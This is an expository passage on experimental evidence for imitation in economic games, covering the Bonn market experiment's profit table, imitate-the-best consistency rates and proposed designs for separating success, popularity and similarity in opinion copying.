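| Firms could see | Long-run prediction | Simulated imitators | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| competitors | 0 | 205 | 605 |
| both | between the other two | 591 | 691 |
| the same role elsewhere | 900 | 855 | 805 |

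In the first round there was no significant difference between the groups. By the second half, their profits were in the order that imitation theory predicts. Learning does not easily explain this, because players who saw their competitors' results and worked out a good reply should have moved towards the Nash profit of 900, not away from it. But the difference in profit between the top and bottom groups was 200 among people and 650 among simulated imitators, so copying can explain only part of what people did.

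Individual choices show a similar pattern. Apesteguia and colleagues report that 58.3% were consistent with imitate-the-best, allowing for people who didn't revise at all. (Their figures for the three groups average to only about 54%.) Random play with the same overall frequencies of actions would have been consistent 34.6% of the time. The margin over chance is much wider than in the grid experiments, partly because a choice among five actions is less likely to match by luck. The chance of imitating also rose with the payoff gap, as it does under proportional imitation.

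In about a third of their choices, players picked an action they hadn't seen anyone use in the previous round, which a pure imitator would never do. Around 10% of players followed imitate-the-best in more than 80% of their decisions, while others matched it no more often than chance. In the questionnaire, quite a few players said they imitated, unlike the 169 volunteers on the grid.

A likely reason for the contrast is that the players had different information. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, they had the payoff table and could see that defecting always earned at least as much as cooperating, so they had little to learn from another person's success. The Bonn players had no payoff table, and Schlag's argument for copying applies to people in roughly that position. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by comparing these experiments, which differ in many other ways, but it would be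 easy to test by giving the payoff table to half the players in one market game.

Other laboratory work compares the behavior of whole populations with the theory's predictions. In *Mentors and Recombinators*, Arigapudi, Edhan and colleagues (2023) cite five studies from 2011 to 2021, including one by Cason and colleagues (2014), as evidence for the predictions of imitative dynamics like the replicator equation. Such a match supports the equation but is much weaker evidence that people copy, since reinforcement can produce the same shares of each strategy.

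### From actions to opinions

The players in these experiments all chose actions that earned them money, and none had to give an opinion. The results still give some idea of how success compares with other reasons for copying.

People may also copy what is common. Traulsen and colleagues found that students were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had cooperated, though even then the probability was below 50%. They concluded that people imitate what is common as well as what is successful. The later analysis of the same students weakens this conclusion, because it found a significant effect of the number of cooperating neighbours only after accounting for the player's own last action.

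People might also copy those who are like them. Players on the grids were anonymous, so they couldn't do this. The Bonn experiment comes closer to testing it, because players with the same role faced the same decision. They didn't know that all roles had the same payoffs, so copying someone with the same role in another market should have been safer than copying a competitor. Yet they imitated significantly more when they saw their competitors. However, having the same role is a much narrower similarity than sharing a background or political party, and may not affect imitation in the same way.

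These experiments are only weak evidence that people adopt the views of the successful, since most opinions earn their holders nothing. They also kept players from talking, which is how people pass on most opinions.

None of the experiments described here varies success, popularity and similarity separately, which a test of whether people copy success would have to do. In such a test, participants could see what four strangers think about a local tax, with one high earner holding one view and three people on ordinary incomes holding the other. The experimenter would vary which strangers shared the participant's background, and hide the incomes from half the participants. If people moved towards the high earner's view only when they could see the incomes, that would be evidence that they copy success.

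Opinion games such as Soares and Fontanari's would need a different test, because in these games the successful view in a group is always the common one. Even data that fitted such a model perfectly could come either from people who copy winners or from people who follow the majority.
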